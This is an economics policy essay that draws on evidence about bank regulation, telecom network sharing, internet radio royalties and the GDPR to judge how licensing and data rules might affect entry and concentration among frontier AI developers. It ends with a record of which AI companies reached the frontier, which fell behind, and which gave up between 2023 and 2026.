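In *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames Dodd-Frank's compliance costs for driving out community banks, which are small local lenders. It reports that their number fell from 6,802 to 4,750 between 2012 and 2019, and it makes a similar argument about licensing AI developers.

States began to relax their limits on bank branches in the 1970s, and from the 1980s larger banks bought thousands of small ones. The four largest banks held 6.2% of the industry's assets in 1984 and 44.2% in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed's *Who Wants to Start a Bank?* Dodd-Frank became law in 2010, so it can't have caused much of that increase.

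After the crisis, few new banks opened to replace those that left. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks failed or merged at about the same rate as before. But while new banks had opened at a rate of more than 100 a year from 2002 to 2008, only four opened from 2011 to 2013. The number of banks fell by 836 between 2007 and 2013. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, estimated that it would have fallen by only 269 with normal entry. If Dodd-Frank reduced the number of banks, it did so mainly by discouraging people from starting them, an effect that a survey of existing banks would miss.

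Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, offered another explanation. A new bank has made few loans, so it keeps much of its money in very short-term lending to other banks. Such lending made up 22% of a new bank's assets on average, compared with less than 4% at small established banks. When the Federal Reserve holds short-term interest rates near zero, as it did from 2008, a new bank earns almost nothing on that money.

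Adams and Gramlich estimated the chance that somebody would open a bank in a given US county in a given year. In their model, that chance depended on the expected profit there, which they predicted from population, income, unemployment, residents' credit records and interest rates. They also included an indicator for 2010 onward to capture the effect of Dodd-Frank. They then predicted how many banks would open nationwide under different conditions.

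| Economic conditions | Post-2010 indicator | Predicted new banks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 |
| 2013 | Off | 34 |
| 2006 | On | 9 |

The weak economy and low interest rates would have cut the number of new banks by 75% without any new regulation. The post-2010 indicator corresponds to a 94% cut in a healthy economy. The two add up to more than 100% because many would-be founders had both reasons to stay out. Multiplying the effects leaves about two new banks a year, which is close to what happened.

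But the indicator captures everything else that changed around 2010, including any unusual effect of near-zero rates. Adams and Gramlich therefore concluded that regulation alone could explain anywhere from none to 93% of the fall. They also noticed that established banks had sharply cut back their expansion into new areas. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) extended its special supervision of new banks from three years to seven. That rule did not apply to established banks, so it cannot explain why they cut back.

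McCord and colleagues argued that the economy could not be the whole explanation. Taken literally, the model predicts almost no new banks even after a full recovery, and many more people opened banks after the 2001 recession, when banks' income from interest was about as low. They did not conclude that regulation was the missing cause. They reported a survey in which the typical small bank's compliance staff had doubled from one person to two, but noted that small banks' running costs had not risen relative to their assets. They suggested waiting to see whether people opened banks again when interest rates rose.

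US interest rates passed 5% in 2023, but investors opened only eight banks that year and six in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Number of new US banks continued to decline in 2024* (2025). This counts against low rates as the main reason so few banks opened over the whole period, though they may well have mattered just after the crisis.

In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) compared the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 with measures of the economy, regulation, technology and population. More regulation was associated with fewer new banks, but they attributed most of the recent decline to technology. An established bank can now serve a distant town online, so there is less reason to open a new bank there. Large banks can also spread the cost of software over more customers.

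The study's evidence is suggestive at best. It measured technology by business investment in computers and software, which has grown enormously since 1960, so its apparent effect could be due to any other slow change. One of the study's measures of regulation was the number of pages in the government's register of rules, which covers every industry. The study also had only 64 yearly observations to separate the effects of eight possible causes.

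Recent events suggest that regulators had kept some founders out. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which approves national banks, received one application in 2024 and approved none. In 2026 it had received 22 and approved 14 by 5 August, according to the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). Federal and state officials had also begun to simplify the process. But only four traditional community banks had opened in 2026 by early July, compared with three in all of 2025 (Seay and Mangulabnan, 2026). Even with easier approval, openings remain far below the 100 or more a year that were normal before the crisis.

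Dodd-Frank probably discouraged some founders, but the evidence does not support blaming it for most of the loss of community banks.

### Banks that stay below a threshold

Dodd-Frank adds duties when a bank's assets exceed certain thresholds, such as $10 billion. Some banks limit their growth to stay below a threshold, and economists can use this behavior to estimate what the extra duties cost without asking bankers.

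Suppose each additional $1 billion of assets brings a bank $10 million a year in profit. If banks that would grow to $10.5 billion stay just under $10 billion instead, they give up about $5 million a year, so the duties must cost them at least that much. If banks that would grow to $11 billion do exceed $10 billion, the duties must cost them less than $10 million a year. Researchers can therefore estimate the cost from the number of banks clustered just below the threshold.

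Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, inferred Dodd-Frank's costs from banks' behaviour and found them substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. Their method counts losses that a survey of compliance spending leaves out. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets must accept a cap on the fees it charges shops for debit card payments, and the lost income never appears in its compliance budget. A bank that stays small to avoid the cap loses the profit from growing. Their estimate is lower than the banks' even though it includes these losses, which is a good reason to be sceptical of companies' reports of their own regulatory costs.

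This doesn't prove that the smallest banks exaggerated in the CSBS survey. Alvero and colleagues measured only the extra cost of crossing a threshold, and a bank with $100 million in assets is far from any threshold. Most of its compliance spending comes from following rules that apply to every bank.

AI developers also have a reason to stay just below compute thresholds, but researchers would struggle to estimate compliance costs from this behaviour because only a handful of developers train models near the American threshold. The United States has thousands of banks, enough for researchers to detect unusual clustering just below a regulatory threshold.

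### Do protected profits make banks careful?

Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) gives the classic argument for limiting competition among banks. A bank's owners keep the profit when a gamble succeeds, but deposit insurance covers much of the loss when a gamble fails badly enough to close the bank. Owners therefore have a reason to gamble, unless closure would also make them lose valuable future profits. Economists call the worth of the profits a bank can expect if it stays in business its charter value.

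Suppose a bank can earn a certain $4 million from safe loans. It could instead make risky loans that earn $10 million half the time and bankrupt it the other half. If the bank has no future profits to protect, the owners expect $5 million from the gamble and prefer it. Now let V be the charter value in millions, which they keep only if the bank survives:

- safe loans are worth 4 + V
- risky loans are worth ½ × (10 + V) = 5 + V/2

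The safe loans are better whenever V is more than 2. Competition lowers expected profits, and if it pushes V below 2, the owners start to gamble.

Keeley used this to explain why so many American banks failed in the 1980s, after deregulation exposed them to more competition. He found that large banks with a higher market value relative to their assets, which he took as a sign of market power, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were safer.

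John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley's argument leaves out the borrowers. Banks with market power charge more for loans, and a borrower who has to repay more may choose a riskier project.

Suppose a company borrows $100 for one of two projects. The safe one has a 98% chance of paying $130, and the risky one has a 90% chance of paying $132. If the project fails, it pays nothing and the company doesn't repay the loan.

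| Interest rate | Company's expected profit, safe project | Company's expected profit, risky project | Bank's expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $24.50 | $24.30 | $102.90 |
| 15% | $14.70 | $15.30 | $103.50 |

If the bank charges 15% interest instead of 5%, the company chooses the risky project over the safe one, and the chance of default rises from 2% to 10%. The bank still expects to receive slightly more at 15%, so if competitors cannot force the rate down, the bank has no reason to charge less.

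The higher rate also earns the bank more from every borrower who repays, which gives it a cushion against defaults. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added this effect in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). They found that more competition could make failure less likely in a very concentrated market but more likely in one that already had many banks, so theory alone doesn't settle the dispute.

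These theories are hard to test by comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones, because risk also affects competition. A wave of failures, for instance, leaves fewer banks. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin, 2017) addresses this problem by estimating how much new competition each bank faced as American states opened their borders to banks from other states. The states did this at different times, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s. The estimates use distances as well as opening dates, because a bank is more likely to enter a nearby market than a distant one. Each opening therefore put more pressure on some banks than on others, even within one state.

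More competition made banks considerably riskier. It also reduced their profits and charter values, as Keeley's argument predicts, and led them to do less lending based on long customer relationships and more business outside traditional banking. This is much better evidence than a simple comparison of markets. However, it covers one country during one period of deregulation, and a change that makes individual banks riskier can still benefit the public through cheaper loans.

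### Too big to fail

Charter value restrains a bank only if its owners expect to lose that value. In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and protected depositors with accounts far above the insurance limit. In 2008 it rescued several much larger institutions. Investors learned that the government would probably not let a very large bank collapse, because its failure could bring down other companies.

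In the example above, suppose the owners expect a rescue to preserve their future profits half the time a gamble fails. The risky loans are then worth 5 + ¾V, and the owners prefer the safe loans only if V is more than 4, rather than 2. In practice, shareholders often lose most of their money in a rescue, as they did at Continental Illinois, and the larger effect is on the bank's lenders. If they expect the government to repay them, they don't charge more when the bank takes risks, and the bank can borrow more cheaply than smaller rivals. Concentration can therefore weaken the caution that Keeley expected from protected profits, and cheap borrowing helps the largest banks grow.

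A large bank can also harm other banks without failing. In *A Quantitative Model of Banking Industry Dynamics*, a dominant bank's lending decisions can weaken other banks' finances even if the banks have never lent to one another.

### What carries over to AI

Keeley's mechanism has a fairly close counterpart in AI. A leading developer that expects large profits for decades would lose them if an accident with its model led governments to shut it down. A developer that is about to run out of money has much less to lose and more reason to release a model early.

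But a bank can protect its charter value by lending cautiously, while an AI developer also has to keep up with its rivals. A bank that turns down a bad loan usually keeps its other customers, but a developer that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to competitors. Large expected profits could therefore make it hurry (see the section on racing). Charter value also doesn't deter harm that nobody traces back to the company. A bank's gambling losses appear in its own accounts, but if a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the developer's profits may be unaffected.

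Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism has no direct counterpart in AI because it depends on debt, and AI customers mostly pay for what they use. Something similar could happen if a few leading developers charged high prices and customers moved to cheaper models with weaker safeguards. Banking research gives no estimate of the size of that effect.

The too-big-to-fail problem could arise in AI in two ways. One is financial. Anthropic's spending commitments are so large that its failure would hurt many suppliers and lenders, and a government might rescue it. Investors who expected a rescue would have less reason to worry about how the company managed its risks.

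If hospitals, banks and government agencies all came to depend on one company's model, a regulator would hesitate to suspend it even after finding a serious danger. The suspension power in the proposed FRONTIER Act would then be hardest to use against the developer whose model could do the most damage. Customers could cope with a suspension more easily if another developer offered a comparable model and they had already tested their systems on it.

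## Telecom, music and privacy law: rules on shared inputs

Data licensing rules apply to something companies need before they have a product to sell, while approval rules for drugs and banks decide who may sell a product. Other industries also depend on shared inputs. Phone companies need lines into people's homes, electronics makers need each other's patents, internet radio stations need recorded songs and advertising companies need personal data. Governments have made owners share some of these inputs, set prices for others and restricted how companies may use the rest.

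Patents and songs resemble training data most closely, because any number of companies can use the same patent or song at once. A phone line is less similar because it usually serves one household, and somebody has to pay to maintain it.

### AT&T's patents

In the 1950s AT&T controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its local phone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that relied on research by Bell Labs, another subsidiary. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing that the group shut out other equipment makers by buying only from itself and refusing to license its patents. The Defense Department, which needed Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for AT&T. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, which left the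 group intact.

The decree required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone who asked. AT&T had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the product's price, and each buyer had to negotiate. The decree also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures the effect on later inventions by counting how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's. It compares 4,533 AT&T patents with about 70,000 from other owners, matched by year, technical field and number of earlier citations. Both groups were cited at the same rate until 1954, the year AT&T offered to license its patents to settle the case. From 1955, the AT&T patents were cited more often. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

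Free licensing raised citations by 17% over the first five years. Start-ups and individual inventors cited the patents 32% more, while large, older companies cited them about 6% more. A royalty of a few per cent seems too small to have held back so many small inventors. Watzinger and colleagues suggest that small companies find it harder than large ones to negotiate licences, and the decree removed the need to negotiate.

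The decree did not measurably increase invention in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Any company could now build a telephone with AT&T's technology, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. The gains came in fields where AT&T did not compete, such as electronics and computing, and 58% of the patents had their main use in those fields. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting independent chip makers get started. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

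The matching makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the study measures inventions, not market shares. The decree also had an unusually small effect on AT&T's own incentive to invent. AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose permitted prices gave it a return on its investments, so it could keep paying for research without patent income. A newspaper has no such guaranteed return. The free licences also covered only patents AT&T already held, and it could still charge reasonable royalties for new ones.

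The study suggests that compulsory licences in AI would help newcomers most when the owner of the data sells no competing product. The New York Times is in roughly the position AT&T had in electronics. Google is closer to AT&T in telephones, because a newcomer licensed to train on YouTube would still have to win customers from a company that owns the leading search engine and Android.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

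A later antitrust case broke up AT&T in 1984 and left local telephone service to regional companies, each dominant in its own territory. In 1996 Congress tried to give them competitors by requiring them to open their networks under the Telecommunications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Local Telephone Competition* describes three ways a newcomer could enter the market: buying the incumbent's service wholesale and reselling it, leasing parts of the incumbent's network (such as the line into a customer's home), or building its own network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based the price of leased parts on what they would cost to build with current technology, regardless of what the incumbent had paid.

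The number of new local carriers rose from 94 in 1996 to 355 in 1998, according to testimony at a U.S. Senate hearing. Investors funded much of this expansion because of market forecasts that proved badly wrong, according to Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*. The bust began in 2000. At least ten of the new carriers filed for bankruptcy in 2001, Institutional Investor's *A necessary evil* (2002) reports, and only 80 to 100 were still operating by 2003. Lehman (2003), in *CLEC*, counted 200 survivors in 2002, but their total market value had fallen from $87 billion to $4 billion in three years.

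The newcomers' share of the market grew throughout the collapse.

| Newcomers' telephone lines | December 1999 | June 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Resold from the incumbent | 3.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Leased parts of the incumbent's network | 2.0 million | 10.9 million |
| Newcomers' own lines | 2.7 million | 6.2 million |
| Share of all US lines | 4.3% | 11.4% |

The number of companies suggested that the Act had failed by 2003, while market share suggested slow progress. Neither measure showed a competitive market. Incumbents still had 88.6% of the lines, and a local market with the same split would have an HHI of at least 7,850.

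Two-thirds of the lines that newcomers added in this period used leased parts of the incumbents' networks, so the right to lease clearly helped them win customers. Whether the Act also caused the bust is less clear. The Congressional Research Service lists excessive optimism about demand, the cost of building networks, a weak economy and unsettled regulation as causes. ALTS, the newcomers' trade association, blamed the incumbents, which had spent more than two years suing to block the Act and were slow to open their networks. Critics of the FCC reply that cheap access drew in more companies than the market could support.

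The companies that leased networks also depended on the FCC continuing to require incumbents to lease them. After a court defeat in 2004, the FCC phased out the rule that let newcomers lease a package of line and switching at a low regulated price. AT&T, by then mainly a long-distance company and one of the largest users of the package, stopped seeking new household customers. Within two years, regional incumbents had bought both AT&T and its rival MCI.

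### Does sharing discourage investment?

A company that expects to lease its network to competitors at a low price has less reason to improve it, and the competitors may prefer leasing to building their own. But a newcomer that starts by leasing may win enough customers to justify building its own network later, and the incumbent may invest more to keep up.

Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, tested these effects with data on more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They scored each country by how many of five access rules it had adopted, such as a duty to lease whole lines. They estimated how the score affected the value of networks and equipment, and how investment affected the score.

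The second estimate matters because regulators tended to demand more sharing after incumbents had invested heavily. Strict rules therefore appear alongside large networks in a simple comparison, which can hide any harm the rules do. Grajek and Röller dealt with this partly by using neighbouring countries' rules and the politics of governing parties, which they assumed would influence telecom rules without directly affecting investment. The simple comparison showed no clear effect, but after the adjustment, stricter access rules reduced incumbents' investment and raised newcomers' total investment, although each newcomer invested less.

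Grajek and Röller estimated that a change in rules about as large as the one older EU members made between 1997 and 2002 would eventually reduce incumbents' infrastructure by 47% and increase newcomers' by 96%. Because incumbents were much larger, Grajek and Röller calculated a net loss of €16.4 billion across the EU.

That total is probably too high even if the underlying estimates are right. Grajek and Röller read changes in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A fall of 0.47 in the logarithm is actually a fall of about 37%, and a rise of 0.96 is a rise of about 161%. With those corrections, the average incumbent loses about €880 million and its competitors gain about €750 million, so the net loss across the EU is a little over €3 billion.

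The estimates are also uncertain. They rest on 110 yearly observations, and the gain for newcomers is not statistically clear. Grajek and Röller acknowledged in a 2011 presentation that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent, had "initiated and supported" the paper. Among the earlier studies they review, one found that low access prices encouraged incumbents to invest, and others found that sharing rules slowed the spread of broadband.

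Investment is also only a means to better or cheaper service. In Britain many companies leased lines from the incumbent and installed their own broadband equipment. *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) found that these companies' entry increased the number of broadband users only in the early years but continued to improve the quality of service after that. Line-sharing probably reduced some incumbents' investment, but customers could still have been better off.

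A low official price for training data could similarly reduce the supply of new works, as in Peukert's model. The risk is greatest for expensive new datasets made specifically for AI, such as expert answers to hard scientific problems, because their makers may have no other way to earn back the cost.

### Internet radio

Over-the-air radio stations in the United States pay songwriters but not performers or record companies. Laws passed in 1995 and 1998 gave the owners of recordings a right to payment from digital services, including internet radio stations (webcasters). The same laws created a statutory licence that lets a webcaster play any commercially released recording at the official rate if it meets certain conditions, such as not letting listeners choose each song.

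The law requires a rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. In 2002 a panel of three arbitrators reviewed 26 contracts between the record industry and webcasters, and decided that only Yahoo's was reliable evidence of that rate. The panel proposed 0.14 cents per song per listener for internet-only stations, and half that for radio broadcasts also streamed online. The Librarian of Congress, who had the final say, set the rate at 0.07 cents for both. Webcasters owed it for everything they had played since October 1998.

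Small webcasters said the rate would put them out of business, and arithmetic supports their claim. A station with an average audience of 1,000 that plays 15 songs an hour delivers 131 million performances a year. At 0.07 cents each, it owes about $92,000. If it earns $40,000 a year from adverts and donations, the royalty is more than twice its income. A royalty of 10% of revenue would have been $4,000.

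A per-song royalty can favour large companies more than a share of revenue does, because they usually earn more from each listener. Yahoo, for example, had a sales force and national advertisers, which hobbyists lacked. Mark Cuban, the former head of a company that Yahoo had bought, wrote in 2002 that he had designed an early version of Yahoo's deal partly to reduce competition. He explained that small webcasters needed to pay a share of revenue, so a price per song would keep them out. The panel used Yahoo's contract to set the rate for everyone.

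The way the government set the rate also put small webcasters at a disadvantage. The parties had to pay the arbitrators as well as their own lawyers, and many small webcasters could not afford to take part. In 2004 Congress replaced the arbitration panels with three salaried judges, the Copyright Royalty Board.

### Special terms for small webcasters

At the end of 2002, Congress passed a law that let the royalty collector, SoundExchange, agree on different terms with small webcasters. For 2003 and 2004, they could pay 10% of their first $250,000 of revenue and 12% of the rest, or 7% of their expenses if that was more, with an annual minimum of at least $2,000. SomaFM, a listener-funded station in San Francisco that had stopped broadcasting in June 2002, returned late that year.

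The dispute resumed in March 2007, when the Copyright Royalty Board set rates that rose from 0.08 cents a song for 2006 to 0.19 cents for 2010 and refused to set a percentage rate for small stations. The judges reasoned that their task was to find a market price and that they could not guarantee every entrant a profit. By 2010 the station in the example would have owed about $250,000. Webcasters organised a day of silence in protest, and Congress again allowed private settlements.

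Under a 2009 agreement, stations with up to $1.25 million in revenue could pay either 12% to 14% of that revenue or 7% of their expenses, whichever was higher. Larger services such as Pandora paid either a reduced rate per song or 25% of revenue, whichever was higher. The terms let small stations keep operating legally but made growth expensive. A small webcaster with $1.25 million in revenue owed $170,000, while one just above that limit owed at least $312,500.

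The special terms expired at the end of 2015, and the next official rates included no discount for small commercial stations. Live365, which hosted thousands of small stations and handled their royalties, lost both the old rates and its investors, and closed in January 2016. A new owner revived it the following year.

This history is good evidence that the small-webcaster terms kept some stations going, but nobody has a reliable count of how many. Webcasters asking for lower rates had a reason to exaggerate the danger. By 2016 they were also losing listeners to services such as Spotify, which let people choose their own songs. Those services cannot use the statutory licence and must negotiate with the record companies.

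Officials designing a statutory licence for AI would face similar decisions about how to charge for it. A fee for each answer a model produces would burden a start-up with many free users, much as the per-song rate burdened a hobby station. If officials based the price on OpenAI's existing contracts, they would repeat the problem of basing the music rate on Yahoo's.

### Website suppliers after the GDPR

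Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data but does not help newcomers get it. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most large websites share visitors' data with outside suppliers that sell their advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos. Under the GDPR, each supplier that handles personal data became a legal risk for the website.

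*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used in 2018. Software that appeared to be a user in France visited each site up to 14 times, from two days before the deadline until early December. A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and most of the cuts came within a few days of it.

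Websites mostly kept the largest suppliers. Johnson and colleagues calculated the HHI from the number of sites that each supplier served.

| HHI | Before the GDPR | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising suppliers | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, concentration among the remaining suppliers fell slightly. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration rose about as much on sites that asked visitors for consent as on sites that did not, so the websites' choices, rather than their visitors', probably favoured the big suppliers. Google may have had the better product, or websites may have trusted it more to comply with the law.

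The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the deadline. The reversal is only partly reassuring, since regulators fined no one in this industry until December 2020 and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because breaking the rules seemed safe. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last longer.

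Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites to compare, because the GDPR also covers foreign sites that serve Europeans. The sudden drop at the deadline is still hard to attribute to anything but the GDPR. The later recovery is harder to interpret, since websites had been adding suppliers for years and would probably have added more in 2018 anyway. The study also measures how many sites used each supplier but not how much they paid, so it doesn't show whether Google gained the power to raise its prices.

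### Apps after the GDPR

Concentration among existing suppliers is a poor measure of how many companies never start. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

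The apps that were never launched probably matter more than the ones that left, many of which had few users. Developers rarely know in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose one new app in 100 becomes popular and nobody can predict which. If launches fall from 1,000 to 500, users lose five popular apps. If developers could predict success, they would cancel only the failures and users would lose almost nothing.

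Janssen and colleagues built this uncertainty into a model of which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one. They estimated that, in the long run, the GDPR reduces app use and the benefit users get from apps by about a third. The estimate excludes any gains to users from better privacy.

The main objection is that other things changed in the Play Store at about the same time. Google was removing low-quality apps and those without a privacy policy, and in 2018 it began requiring new apps to support recent versions of Android. Part of the fall may therefore be due to Google's own rules. The store is worldwide, so a clean comparison group that would separate out their effect is as hard to find as it was for websites. The long-run estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how much users value variety. A one-third fall in apps does not imply a one-third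 fall in companies, since one developer can publish dozens of apps.

Studies of venture capital found that investment in European technology companies fell after the GDPR relative to investment elsewhere, which offers some support from a different comparison. Together, the evidence makes a real fall in entry likely, though perhaps smaller than the app figures imply.

### When a rule on inputs opens a market

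The right to use an input helped newcomers most when they could also reach customers. Free access to AT&T's patents led to new inventions in electronics but not in telephones. The 1996 Telecommunications Act worked better because it covered the lines into people's homes. The equivalent bottleneck in frontier AI is computing power, so cheap access to data is more likely to increase the number of companies behind the frontier than the number at it.

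A right of access doesn't help companies that can't afford the price. AT&T's patents were free, and small companies responded the most. Webcasters had an equally complete right to use recordings, but many could afford to use it only while Congress and SoundExchange let them pay a share of revenue. An AI law that sets a price for access could avoid years of emergency bargaining by letting small developers pay a percentage of revenue from the start, and raising that percentage gradually as they grow.

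The GDPR concentrated a market, at least briefly, without imposing a fee. Websites were unsure what the law required and cut back to the suppliers they trusted. Unsettled copyright law could likewise push AI customers towards suppliers they trust. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI already promise to cover many business customers' costs if a copyright owner sues them over a model's output, and the same promise from a start-up is worth much less. A clear licence that any developer can buy would reduce that advantage, while a vague duty to respect copyright, with large penalties, would increase it.

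Newcomers also need access terms that last. The webcasters' special rates ran out in 2015, and the FCC withdrew the cheapest form of leasing less than ten years after the 1996 Act. Short terms would also hurt a frontier developer that trains on licensed data, because it can't easily remove one archive from a finished model. If its licence lasts three years and the price then doubles, the developer may have to pay the higher price or retrain the model. A permanent right to keep using models trained under the licence would protect a small developer more than a low opening price.

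## The record of entry among AI developers

AI has its own record, covering nearly four years, of companies entering the field, falling behind and coming back. Comparing the dates in this record with those of the data deals and safety laws rules out some explanations for why companies left.

### Who reached the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from more than 50 tests, suits this comparison because it puts old and new models on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Artificial Analysis changes its tests too often for comparisons across years. For example, Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark*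 (2026), published in April, but 43 in its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published in July.

The table uses Epoch AI's published scores as of 1 September 2026. It compares the best model anyone had released by that date with each developer's closest new model of the year.

| Points behind the record | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Record | Record | Record | Record |
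| Anthropic | 5.1 | Record | 0.9 | Record |
| Google | 9.3 | 1.5 | Record | 1.6 |
| xAI | No score | 5.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Meta | 12.6 | 1.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Moonshot | No score | No score | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Alibaba | 13.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 30.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | No score | No score | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Mistral | 8.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 19.2 |
| *Data deals and safety laws* | *Axel Springer licence (December)* | *Reddit, Financial Times and News Corp licences* | *Fair use rulings (June), EU rules (August), Anthropic settlement (September)* | *California's law (January), EU fines possible (August)* |

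If a frontier developer is one that came within five points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace, there was one in 2023, seven in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in the first eight months of 2026. With an eight-point limit, the counts are two, eight, seven and nine. Depending on the limit, the number of frontier developers therefore fell by three or rose by two between 2025 and 2026. The scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, which is more than enough to move Moonshot across the five-point limit. Before September 2024, five points represented about ten months of progress, so the table makes 2024 look more crowded than it was.

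The very top has been much less open. OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records, Anthropic set three and Google set two. No company has kept the lead for long since GPT-4, which held it for 352 days. The next-longest lead lasted 98 days.

By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported in July that the number of developers with a model scoring above 50 on the firm's index had risen from two to six in six weeks. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai and Meta. Google was not among them, although it took first place on the index less than four months later. Counts like this depend partly on which developers have released a model recently.

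### Arrivals and returns

xAI was the fastest to arrive. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three in user votes. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. In July 2025 Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record. xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and its August 2026 model was 6.3 points behind.

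Meta left the frontier of AI development and later returned. Its Llama 3.1 model was one point behind the record in July 2024, but Llama 4 was almost 12 points behind in April 2025. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI group. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, six points behind the record. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind the two leading models, according to Artificial Analysis figures reproduced by The Code. Meta's next model, Muse Wonder, did less well on the index's harder tests. In November, Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* gave it 44 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

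Alibaba and DeepSeek first came within five points of the record in 2024, and Moonshot did so in November 2025. Their models had improved by 2026, but all three were further behind because the record had risen quickly. It has kept rising since. The website Globaia, using a later version of Epoch AI's scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, compared with 162 for the best model in August.

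New companies still enter the field, but they trail the leaders. Thinking Machines, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in early 2025, released models in July 2026 that scored about 12 points below the record.

### Why companies gave up

Several companies have stopped trying to build the largest models, and the reasons they gave were mostly about money.

- **Adept** said in June 2024, when its founders left for Amazon, that continuing to build its own general models would have meant spending a lot of its attention on raising funds.
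- **Character.ai** said in August 2024 that many more trained models had become available, so it would rely more on other companies' models.
- **Aleph Alpha**, a German company, moved away from building large models that year. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business.
- **01.AI**, a Chinese company whose model was about nine points behind GPT-4 in late 2023, stopped training its largest models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in early 2025 that only the big technology companies could afford to continue.

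None of these companies blamed copyright payments or safety laws. This is some evidence that neither caused their exits, because technology companies complain readily about regulation, and blaming a law is less embarrassing for a founder than admitting that investors lost interest. But a company that has just made a deal with Amazon or Google has reason to describe its exit in friendly terms, and anyone deterred from starting a company would probably not have announced it. The clearest case of founders blaming copyright is still ROSS, which built a legal search tool, not a frontier model.

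The dates when these companies gave up are better evidence than the statements. They all gave up before the EU's rules for general-purpose models or any American safety law took effect. Mistral, the EU's leading developer, went from 2.5 points behind the record in July 2024 to 11.7 points behind in May 2025, also before the EU rules applied. The AI Act had been law since August 2024, so investors could have reacted to it in advance, but they had not yet seen the detailed guidance on what developers would have to do.

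Capital fits the pattern better. Abbott and Marar cite the amounts independent developers had raised by March 2024: $5 billion for Anthropic, $641 million for Aleph Alpha, $553 million for Mistral, $435 million for Cohere and $321 million for AI21 Labs. Only Anthropic, which had raised nearly eight times as much as the next company, went on to set records. But investors also give more money to companies that already look likely to succeed, so the figures do not prove that capital caused Anthropic's success.

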